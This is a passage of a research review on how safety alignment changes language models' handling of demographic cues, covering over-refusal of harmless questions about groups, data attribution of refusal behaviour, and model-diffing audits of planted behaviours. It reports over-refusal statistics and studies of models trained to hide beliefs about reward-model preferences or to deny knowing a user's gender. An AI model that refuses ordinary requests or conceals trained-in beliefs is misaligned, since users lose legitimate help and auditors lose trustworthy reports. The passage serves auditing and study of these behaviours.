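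Some recent evidence suggests that safeguards depend on particular words. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. They used a guessing game in which another participant reports a chip's colour and the model estimates how reliable the report is. A model could decline to judge the participant, in effect ignoring the report. In the configuration with the largest gap, the model declined 46% of the time when the participant was described as Black and 9% when described as white. In their explanations, the models cited race for "Black" but not for "negro" in Spanish prompts, and never for "Indigenous".

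This supports Sun and colleagues' general idea that a safeguard can miss a group when the wording is unfamiliar. But a prompt that calls a participant "negro" in Spanish is plainly about a person, so the models probably didn't confuse the word with the colour. They may have learned to be cautious about certain English words. Arnold and colleagues observed only behaviour and had no base models to compare.

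Making a demographic concept more prominent changes some models' behaviour more than others'. When *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) made it clearer in the prompt that a task was about gender, most models' pronoun choices changed. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, a close successor of the model that Sun and colleagues steered, were unusually resistant to this change.

A direct test would use the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Researchers could check whether the refusal signal on the implicit prompts is higher for names than for "black" and "white", then ablate the direction. If a safeguard that works through this direction keeps the score for names down, ablation should raise that score towards 91%. Testing for a safeguard that changes the model's answers without making it refuse might require a different direction, estimated from biased and unbiased replies to the same prompts.

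### Other comparisons before and after alignment

Implicit racial bias is common in other aligned models. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found it in all ten models they tested, and the bias was stronger for race than for any other category. Because they didn't test base models, their results can't show that alignment increased the bias.

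Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of base and aligned models. They had each model choose between two job candidates whose CVs explicitly stated race, gender and disability. After alignment, the advantage for Black candidates was 413% larger, the advantage for women was 396% larger, and the penalty for disabled candidates was 152% larger. So aligned models lean towards Black candidates when the prompt states race, which is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result for names.

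As with the word pairs, much of this increase probably comes from the aligned models doing the task better. The base models' choices hardly depended on the candidates' qualifications. Alignment multiplied the weight on each qualification by between 3.35 and 4.52. It multiplied the Black advantage by 5.13, so that advantage grew by only 13% to 53% relative to qualifications. It multiplied the disability penalty by only 2.52, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications than it had before alignment.

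Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked inside OLMo 3 32B. They changed one candidate's stated race from White to Black and measured how far the change in activation pointed towards choosing that candidate:

effect = (h_Black − h_White) · (u₁ − u₂)

Here h is the activation at the last token, and u₁ and u₂ are the vectors the model uses to produce the answers "1" and "2". Alignment barely changed this effect in early layers but raised it by 0.440 at the last layer. For disability, alignment lowered the effect at the last layer by 0.083.

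Sun and colleagues placed the important change in early layers, which seems to conflict with the hiring result because the two studies measured different things. The hiring measure shows how strongly race affects the answer, and early layers rarely contain the answer in a form that can be decoded with the output vectors. The hiring result suggests that the readout changed, but it doesn't show that the encoding of race stayed the same.

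Evidence on gender also points to a change in readout. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, fine-tuned three chat models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. They gave the models sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation made the person male or female. For "electrician" in Llama 3.1 8B, the score went from −0.90, almost always male, to −0.17. The activations for different professions still differed along a gender direction, less than before but more than along random directions.

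To test whether this remaining information mattered, Bouchouchi and colleagues told the fine-tuned model to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have. The spread between male and female professions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to 0.39, close to the 0.44 before fine-tuning. Ablating the gender direction cut it to 0.11. The instruction explicitly called for old gender roles, so a model could follow it without having any hidden bias, but the result shows that the model had kept the associations and could use them. Because the models were already instruction-tuned, the study covers one narrow fine-tune, which is a cleaner comparison than one between a base model and a chat model.

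A model's activations can still represent a demographic concept when the input is ambiguous. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to see. When forced to guess, the models called babysitters male 72% to 97% of the time, although their activations often leaned female. The female signal peaked in the middle layers and weakened before the output. If Llama 3 handled race the same way, its activations would represent race on ambiguous prompts, but that representation would lose its influence in later layers.

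Several other comparisons found that much of the base model's structure survives fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that instruction tuning reduced gender bias somewhat, but that the biases of the base and tuned models correlated above 0.98. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models' answers more expert but did not much change how demographic groups ranked. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a similar argument about partisan leanings in Llama 3.1 8B. If alignment removed race from Llama 3's early representations, that would be an exception, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that alignment changed what Llama 3 writes.

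None of these studies repeats the race-or-colour test on another model. Even if someone confirmed the result in Llama 3, that would not show that safety examples caused it, because "aligned" covers everything Meta did after pretraining. Ordinary instruction data includes many requests about colours, lists and word games. Training on these could make a model treat "black" as a colour in a word game, even without any examples about race.

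Separating these causes requires checkpoints from different stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared OLMo 2 checkpoints after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to study another kind of bias, in which a hint in the prompt sways the model's answer. Across four model families, the direction for this bias in the base models was only weakly related to the one in the aligned models, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. The base models also almost never followed the hints, so comparing behaviour alone would have missed this weak precursor. Running the race-or-colour test on the same series of checkpoints, with names and plain colours as controls at every stage, would show when the model began to treat "black" as a colour and whether the test worked before that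 point.

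## Which training examples tied which concepts to refusal?

Comparing checkpoints can narrow a change down to one stage of training, but a stage may contain millions of examples. If a model began during supervised fine-tuning to refuse the question about Somali holidays, a developer needs to know which examples were responsible to repair the data. Data attribution tries to estimate this. Most earlier work traced a model's outputs back to training examples. Several papers from 2026 trace internal concepts instead, and one tries to trace the links between concepts and refusal.

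### Estimating the effect of one example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large dataset takes too much compute, so influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Suppose a "model" is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average loss ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 3. To estimate how θ would change without the 6, an influence function here divides the gradient of that example's loss by the number of examples, which gives (3 − 6)/3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be about 0.1%.

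A language model has billions of weights, and the quantity of interest is usually the loss on some query q, a prompt with a reply. The loss is high when the model finds the reply improbable. For a training example z, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows how that example pulls on each weight, and ∇L(q) is the corresponding gradient for the query. H describes how sharply the training loss curves, which matters because the same pull moves the weights further where the loss is flat. In the toy model, H is 1. A positive score means that removing z would make the reply less probable, so z helped teach the model that reply.

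Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list several reasons to distrust these scores in neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has, and the usual corrections change what the score measures. Retraining also gives somewhat different results each time. The effects of single examples can also fail to show the effect of many examples together. In the set of 1,000 prompts, 450 refusals named a group, and deleting any one of them would hardly matter because the other 449 teach the same thing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted examples.

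To test the scores, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring examples were among the removed sentences. In the models trained on the most text, up to 86% were for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% were in these models, though the share was higher in models trained on less text. A simple keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

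The mistakes resemble the shortcuts that tie concepts to refusal. For the query that Paris is the capital of France, a typical influential sentence mentioned only Paris or only France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten examples named just one of the two entities in a fact, and 19% named both. Likewise, using a model's refusal of the Somali question as the query might return examples that mention Somalia, examples about festivals, or any refusal with the same opening words.

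A contrast between two nearly identical queries can remove some of this:

contrast(z) = influence(z, q₁) − influence(z, q₂)

Here q₁ could be a refusal of the question about Somali families, and q₂ the same refusal of the question about Danish families. An example that teaches refusal in general would raise both terms, so its effects would mostly cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this kind of contrast was essential for two of their four grammatical patterns but made little difference for the other two or for facts.

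### From outputs to concepts

A developer usually wants to explain a tendency that appears in many replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replaced the loss on the query with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. If v is a direction for the concept and a(q) the activation on the query, the score becomes

concept influence(z) = −∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

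The minus sign makes the score positive when z strengthened the concept. If v were the refusal direction, the score would estimate how much each example raised the refusal signal on the Somali question.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. They ranked the examples by ordinary influence and by concept influence, which used a direction for malicious replies, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept influence reduced malicious behaviour more than ordinary influence did on all four datasets. For a query about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while concept influence picked out examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

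The sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature with the highest concept influence concerned slavery and race relations. The examples about race may have taught malice, or malicious examples in the dataset may only have often discussed race. If the direction used to represent a concept mixes it with another, the influence scores will mix them too. When the "harm" direction is u + 0.8v, as in the 1,000 prompts, a training example can score highly by strengthening the model's response to group names.

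Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut, scoring each example by v · a(z), which measures how far its activation points along the concept. This needs no gradients, runs about 20 times faster and can be used before training. On real conversations from OpenAssistant, a model trained on the safest 5% by this score followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But on a dataset of faulty school mathematics, whose examples do not look malicious, the shortcut sometimes failed completely.

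In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced parts of a model to training examples. They mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. They estimated each example's influence on the head's performance instead of the model's loss, using only the head's weights. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they removed the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the data from the period when the heads emerge. The heads then formed more slowly, while removing the same number of random examples made almost no difference. Many of the influential examples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or meaningless text, which few people would have picked out by reading the data.

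However, the heads eventually became about as strong without those examples, and they still developed somewhat when the researchers masked a random 95% of the data, so the influential examples mostly affected how quickly the heads developed. If safety training ties a group's name to refusal in the same gradual way, deleting a short list of examples would only delay the shortcut. But the voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that a small set of examples can change the outcome when the data is ambiguous, since 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse a model's choices. The usefulness of a ranked list of examples depends largely on which case refusal resembles, and that has to be tested.

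Researchers can also look for concepts in the data before any training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched preference data for SAE features that differ between the preferred and rejected replies. Their search of Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data, showed that training would weaken safeguards, and the trained model did resist jailbreaks less well than the supervised version. This fits the rise in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues measured after preference training. The method largely misses demographic cues, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt and features for any group it names mostly cancel out. Finding those cues would require comparing prompts where the preferred reply refuses with prompts where it answers.

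### Attributing the link between a concept and refusal

These methods show which examples strengthened a concept, but a readout change alters only the concept's connection to refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to trace that connection to training examples. They summarise a model's refusals in a simple equation and then estimate how each example would change it.

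They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained an SAE with 12,288 features on its layer 10, where ablating and adding the refusal direction had worked best. From these they kept 75 features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. For each evaluation prompt, they recorded the 75 activations, x, and a refusal score, y, the logarithm of the probability that the reply opens with "I can't". Ridge regression then finds the coefficients w that minimise

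Σ (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

The λ term keeps the coefficients small. If X holds the activations for all prompts, one row per prompt, the solution is

w = U⁻¹Xᵀy, where U = XᵀX + λI

Habibi and colleagues call w a symbolic policy. Features with positive coefficients predict refusal, and features with negative coefficients predict compliance.

To attribute the policy to a training pair (a prompt with a reply), they made one simulated gradient step on that pair and measured the evaluation prompts again. The step changes the activations by ΔX and the refusal scores by Δy. The new coefficients must satisfy

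(U + ΔU)(w + Δw) = (X + ΔX)ᵀ(y + Δy)

Multiplying this out, subtracting Uw = Xᵀy and dropping products of two small changes gives

Δw ≈ U⁻¹XᵀΔy + U⁻¹(ΔXᵀy − ΔU w), where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

The first term is the output pathway, in which the model becomes more or less likely to refuse the same prompts. The second is the activation pathway, in which the features respond differently to those prompts.

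A case with one feature and two prompts shows both. Let the activations be x = (1, 1), the refusal scores y = (2, 0) and λ = 1. Then

w = (x · y) / (x · x + λ) = 2/3 ≈ 0.667

If training raises the second refusal score to 1, so that y = (2, 1), the coefficient becomes 3/3 = 1.0. The formula predicts this exactly, because w is linear in y.

If training instead makes the feature more active on the second prompt, so that x = (1, 2), the coefficient falls to 2/6 ≈ 0.333. The feature's link with refusal weakens because it now responds more to a prompt with a low refusal score. The formula only approximates this change. With Δx = (0, 1), Δx · y is 0 and ΔU is 2, so the predicted change is (0 − 2 × 0.667)/3 ≈ −0.444, compared with a true change of −0.333. The prediction is closer for a smaller step, from 1 to 1.1, where it is −0.0444 and the true change is −0.0436.

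The two pathways only roughly match the distinction between representation change and readout change. If training makes early layers encode a request as more harmful, the refusal score rises too, so a representation change can appear in the output pathway. For the activation pathway, Habibi and colleagues hold at zero any feature that was inactive on a prompt before the step, so they cannot detect a feature that becomes active on new prompts, a kind of change that Galichin and colleagues found to be common. Encoding the new activations with the SAE and refitting the regression would avoid both this problem and the approximation error, with little extra computation.

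### How well the equation predicts refusals

The policy is a surrogate for the model, and attributions to it are informative only so far as it behaves like the model. Habibi and colleagues fitted it to three sets of prompts and tested it on held-out ones:

| Evaluation prompts | Accuracy of the policy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
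| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

On the first set, the improvement of 4.7 points amounts to about 50 of roughly 1,065 test prompts. The third result is the most worrying because the 75 features, which were chosen because they differ between harmful and harmless prompts, predict the model's refusals less accurately than the harmful or harmless label does. Llama refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would be right about 81% of the time.

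The refusal score may be part of the problem, since about 12% of refusals don't use the phrase "I can't". The policy also classifies a prompt as refused when the predicted score is above about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. In the later retraining test, the same model's average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts was 63%. Unless Habibi and colleagues measured the two probabilities differently, the policy's predictions must be very far from the actual scores.

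The regression also has no intercept, the constant that would normally account for the average score. Because log-probabilities are never positive and these activations are never negative, many coefficients have to be negative to bring the predictions down to the right level. Habibi and colleagues explain the large negative coefficients on harm-related features mainly by the model's failure to refuse such requests reliably. The sign of a coefficient is poor evidence for that explanation, though it may be true of some features.

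### The feature for religious and ethnic groups

A feature labelled as requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups has one of the most negative coefficients, −3.14 on harmful prompts. The coefficient was negative in all six fits, including three on smaller random samples, and ranged from −4.27 to −2.42.

Refusal rates provide separate evidence about this feature. Against a baseline of 42.9%, Llama refused 36.9% of prompts on which the feature's activation was between 0.5 and 1, and 26.7% of those on which it was higher. The baseline matches neither the rate for harmful prompts nor the 32.0% for all prompts, so it presumably describes some other subset. Still, the downward trend suggests that the model initially linked this subject to compliance. On harmful requests, such a link would leave the groups concerned with too little protection.

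Habibi and colleagues then simulated a training step on each of 200 pairs, 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with answers. All 200 steps moved the feature's coefficient towards refusal, and those on refusals moved it further. The two kinds of pair changed the feature's activations about equally, so the difference came from the output pathway. This is consistent with a readout change but, for the reasons above, doesn't prove one.

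In the pair with the largest effect on this coefficient, the prompt is "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English" and the reply is a refusal. Habibi and colleagues think more data of this type could correct the coefficient. But the request looks harmless. A teacher or a doctor might ask it, and the obvious answers include growing up elsewhere, deafness and a stroke. An example like this would teach a model to refuse questions because they touch on nationality, as would a harmless prompt in the set of 1,000 that names a group and that someone has wrongly labelled for refusal.

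The same rise in the coefficient could therefore mean that the model is learning to refuse either demeaning requests about ethnic groups or any question about them. The two fits restricted to harmful prompts can't separate these possibilities, because they include no harmless questions about ethnic groups. Finding this pair was still useful, because someone reading a list of the most influential refusals would probably notice that the pair doesn't belong there.

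### A story about a warthog

Another refusal in the training set responds to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". The simulated step on this pair also moved the coefficients of several features about protected groups. Habibi and colleagues list ten features, ranked by how unusual the change was:

z-score = (change from this pair − average change over all pairs) / standard deviation over all pairs

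Seven of them show how much the ranking depends on this choice:

| Feature label | Change in coefficient | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.884 |
| Religious or ethnic groups | +0.532 | 2.032 |
| Demeaning requests about protected groups | +0.204 | 1.944 |
| Demeaning stereotypes of characters | +0.413 | 1.943 |
| Fraud, hoaxes and misinformation | +0.463 | −1.881 |
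| Copyright permission | −0.126 | 1.879 |
| Trivia and everyday productivity | +0.944 | 1.782 |

By z-score, the pair mainly affected the violence feature, as one would hope. By raw change, it affected trivia most, and violence ranks only sixth of the ten features. The two measures have opposite signs for fraud and copyright. The pair pushed the fraud feature towards refusal, but much less than most pairs did. It pushed the copyright feature towards compliance, again less than most. Habibi and colleagues describe the copyright result as a shift towards compliance, which is correct for the raw change but not relative to the other pairs.

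The feature for religious and ethnic groups ranks second on both measures, so its movement doesn't depend on the choice of ranking. Habibi and colleagues attribute such spillover to different behaviours sharing the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers some support from actual training, where the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of safety fine-tuning.

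A less interesting explanation for the spillover is that the regression has no intercept. Without one, a pair that makes the model slightly more inclined to refuse everything will tend to raise many coefficients at once, including those for ethnic groups and trivia. In the earlier example with x = (1, 1) and y = (2, 0), raising both refusal scores by 1 doubles the coefficient from 0.667 to 1.333, although the feature is equally active on both prompts and can't explain any difference between them. The z-scores correct for what is typical of each feature, but not for a pair that has a strong effect overall. Adding an intercept would show how much of the spillover remains.

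Another of their examples has the same weakness. A refused question about penis size moved the feature for ordinary harmless enquiries by +2.374, more than any other feature. They take this as a sign that the model may be learning to withhold information in general, but the z-score is only 0.457, so many other pairs moved that feature about as much. They would have expected a feature for sexual content to respond instead, but none of the 75 labels describes such a feature. The closest label is about grooming and abuse.

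The labels are approximate. A language model wrote them from example prompts, and two people who checked 25 of them gave an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Habibi and colleagues mark the feature for religious and ethnic groups as polysemantic, meaning it also responds to unrelated content. Some of its movement may have nothing to do with religion or ethnicity.

### Retraining without the suspect pairs

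A simulated step is only a prediction, so Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data. The first had all 200 pairs. For the second, an automatic rule removed 86 pairs whose overall influence went against their label. For the third, two of the researchers checked which features each of 48 suspicious refusals moved most, and removed the 34 refusals that moved no relevant feature in the expected direction.

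The first two columns of results are counts by a language-model judge, worked out from the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports. The last comes from the probability of "I can't" on a larger set:

| Training data | Refused, of 100 harmful prompts | Refused, of 100 harmless prompts | Average probability of "I can't", harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74 | 4 | 1% |
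| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 30% |
| 114 pairs, after the automatic rule | 96 | 36 | 26% |
| 166 pairs, after human review | 96 | 28 | 21% |

Fine-tuning on only 200 pairs made the model refuse more than a third of harmless prompts. Removing the 34 reviewed pairs lowered that share by ten percentage points with almost no loss of safety, which raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%. The starting model, at 85.0%, was still slightly more accurate than any fine-tuned model.

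The improvement may simply come from training on a smaller share of refusals. All 34 removed pairs were refusals, so the third dataset had 66 refusals and 100 answers instead of 100 of each. The automatic rule left 53 refusals and 61 answers. Across the three datasets, over-refusal falls as the ratio of refusals to answers falls, as one would expect if the choice of pairs didn't matter. Removing 34 refusals at random would test this, but Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such a control. Chen and colleagues included random removal, which makes their causal claim much stronger.

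Each model was also trained with a single random seed, and the prompts used to select pairs overlapped with those used to test the result. The reviewers saw both the prompts and the SAE features, so the human review needs a control in which reviewers see only the prompts. Someone who read only "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" might have rejected the refusal anyway. The reviewers' agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.57, where 1 is perfect).

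### Looking for a demographic shortcut

This method can't identify which examples tied which concepts to refusal during Llama's own safety training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been through that training when Habibi and colleagues started, and Meta has not released the data. Their scores estimate how 200 further pairs would change a model that already refuses most harmful requests. A pair that barely changes this model might have had a large effect early in safety training, when the link between a concept and refusal was still forming.

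OLMo 3 would allow a better test because its checkpoints and safety data are public. Researchers could start from the base model and run the attribution on the pairs OLMo 3 was actually trained on. They would also have to choose features differently. Habibi and colleagues kept only features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A fair evaluation set should name groups equally often in both, but a feature for nationality could then fail that criterion and be excluded. Researchers would need to include it deliberately, along with harmless questions that differ only in the group named.

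Even then, a coefficient describes only a correlation, so researchers would still have to ablate the feature to test whether it affects refusal. To show that a particular set of pairs created the link, they would have to retrain without those pairs, and again without an equal number of random refusals. They could also replace the suspect refusals with good answers, which keeps the prompts and dataset size the same. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares this kind of change with deletion and upweighting. For the request about people who cannot speak English, the replacement would be an ordinary list of reasons. If this replacement lowered refusals of harmless questions about nationality more than rewriting a random refusal did, the pair would be a cause of the shortcut.

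## Do these methods find a change that researchers planted on purpose?

Researchers have no list of the shortcuts a model learned during safety fine-tuning. If a crosscoder finds a feature for hostile remarks about nationalities, or data attribution flags a suspicious refusal, they can't look up whether the model really depends on a shortcut. A search that finds nothing is even harder to judge, because the model may have no shortcut or the method may have missed it.

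To test a method against a known answer, researchers train a specific behaviour into a model, apply the method without using any knowledge of that behaviour, and score the result. The scores apply to safety training only if the planted change resembles the changes that safety training makes, and for most planted models the resemblance is weak.

### Reading an average difference

The best results come from the activation difference lens, a very simple method. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 33 models with planted changes, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as a wrong way to bake cakes. Six gave bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game around a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from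 training on sequences of numbers.

The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At a middle layer, it averages the difference between the two models' activations, separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ̄ⱼ = average over passages of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The result is a constant shift that the fine-tuned model adds to its activations whatever the input. Minder and colleagues interpret this shift in two ways. The first is to insert it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, so that the model "repeats" whichever word the shift most resembles. For a model whose planted subject was cake, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Across the models with planted subjects, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject, at whichever of the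 five positions worked best.

The second way is steering, which means adding the shift to every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests. The researchers make the shift as strong as they can without making the text incoherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model wrote about a baking method, and the steered cat model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

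To measure how useful this is, they gave the words and the steered replies to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's guess from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, the guess must identify the general topic to get a 2 and specific facts to get a higher grade.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
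|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped far more than extra conversation did. But the 91% refers only to identifying the broad subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that refuses questions about Somali holidays, an equivalent guess would be "nationalities", which doesn't establish whether the model refuses too much, refuses too little or was just trained on a lot of text about geography.

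### Mixed training data hides the traces

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the shift with the original model's value. If δ̂ is the shift rescaled to length one, then

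h′ = h_tuned − (δ̂ · h_tuned) δ̂ + (δ̂ · h_original) δ̂

Suppose the shift lies along the first of two numbers, the fine-tuned activation is (3, 1) and the original is (1, 0). Restoring the first number to its original value gives (1, 1), which keeps the effect of training on the second. Replacing the shift in this way made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift is overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions got slightly worse, but replacing other directions worsened them by about as much.

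The researchers then kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, so some of the drop came from the planted behaviour being weaker rather than better hidden.

Broad chat tuning, which is already a mixture, left minimal or no detectable traces. This suggests the method may work poorly on safety training, where safety examples can be a small share of the data. In OLMo 3's supervised stage, the safety set CoCoNot contributes only about one example in 190. Other safety sets raise the proportion, but it is probably still far below the one in two at which the agents were already failing. The comparison is rough because web text and instruction data may dilute a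 signal differently.

I would expect a demographic shortcut to be hard to detect for another reason as well.

 Averaging over unrelated text can reveal only a shift that is present nearly all the time, whereas a shortcut depends on a cue. If safety training adds a vector v to the activation whenever a passage names a group, and 2% of the passages do, the average shift is only 0.02v. A more suitable measurement would use matched prompts:

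(average difference on prompts that name a group) − (average difference on the same prompts without the name)

A constant shift cancels out, leaving v. But a researcher has to suspect in advance that the refusal depends on group names. None of the 33 planted models has a refusal like that, so they can't be used to test how well this would work.

Crosscoders run into a related problem, because their bias towards shared features makes them likely to miss rare, small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* therefore adds a term to the training loss:

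‖Δ − (D_tuned − D_original) z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z holds the feature strengths, and each D contains one model's feature vectors. Shared features are excluded from this term, so the remaining features must account for the difference. The training text includes replies that the two models wrote to the same general prompts, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

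On ten planted models of the same four kinds, the method consistently found features that changed the planted behaviour when steered. In a model trained on bad advice, one of the strongest features was for apologies, phrases such as "cannot comply", and appeals to ethical standards, so the method can detect a change that involves refusal. By default it also trains on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have, but leaving that data out reportedly made no qualitative difference. Overall, the method performed about as well as the activation difference lens, which needs no dictionary.

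### Comparing the scores of possible next words

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes in the models' predictions instead of their activations. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. After any text x, the change in a token's score is

Δᵥ(x) = score in the tuned model − score in the original model

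With the recommended settings, the method computes this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear on.

This can pick up changes that rarely show in the model's writing. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 100,000, the model will still almost never write the word, but the word's log-probability rises by 2.3, which may be enough to put "cake" on the list.

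In the experiments with mixed data, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words than the activation difference lens at every ratio, and agents given its words guessed better. The most diluted mixture had two web passages for every planted document, which is far less diluted than safety data in a full training set.

Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief that graders like chocolate in any recipe, and "Kotlin", which matches one about the programming language. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

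Even a third may be an overestimate, because "tech" counts as a match for a belief about discussions of technology, and "math" for a belief about reassuring people that mathematics is hard. With 52 beliefs, some common words will match one by accident, and running the method on an unrelated fine-tune would show how many. The tokens also identify only the subject of a belief. Someone who saw "Kotlin" would still have to find out that the belief concerns nullable types, and someone who saw "Somali" would not learn what the model does when it reads that word.

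The method can find a conditional change if the text meets the condition, so the results depend heavily on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief that applies only to replies in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. To look for a demographic shortcut, researchers could use harmless requests that name many different groups and compare scores at the start of the reply, checking in particular whether the score for "Sorry" rises.

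A second version of the method groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, it produced one list about baking and another mostly about code. A third list consisted of capitalised word fragments, which Kocher and colleagues trace to the headings of the synthetic documents. Separating topics this way could help with safety fine-tunes, whose data covers many subjects.

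### A model that assumes its user is a woman

The planted change in one model is fairly similar to a response to a demographic cue. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to answer every user as if she were a woman while denying that it knew her gender. They used 500 first-person questions whose answers depend on gender, on subjects such as health guidelines. They added examples of the model denying that it knew the user's gender, and ten times as much unrelated data.

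Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used this model to compare two ways of describing what fine-tuning changed. Both start with the replies of the original and fine-tuned models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the language-model baseline, a model lists the differences between each pair of replies. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes the replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies, and turns those features into sentences.

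Neither method looks inside the two models under comparison. The SAE describes their replies, so the study tells us little about crosscoders.

A judge then checked each sentence on 500 new prompts, deciding which model it fitted better, if either. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers:

frequency = share of prompts on which the sentence fits one model better

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it fits the predicted model

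Accuracy and frequency are reported separately because a combined score can mislead. For a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods discovered the harmful advice. The sentence describing it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, or about 17. If the score were the percentage of all prompts where a sentence was right minus the percentage where it was wrong, this sentence would tie with one that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time.

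Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and language models rated their findings as about equally interesting. The baseline's descriptions were more abstract, scoring 3.0 out of 5 for abstraction compared with 1.33 for the SAE method. For example, when a new version of Gemini began using more tables, the baseline reported tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

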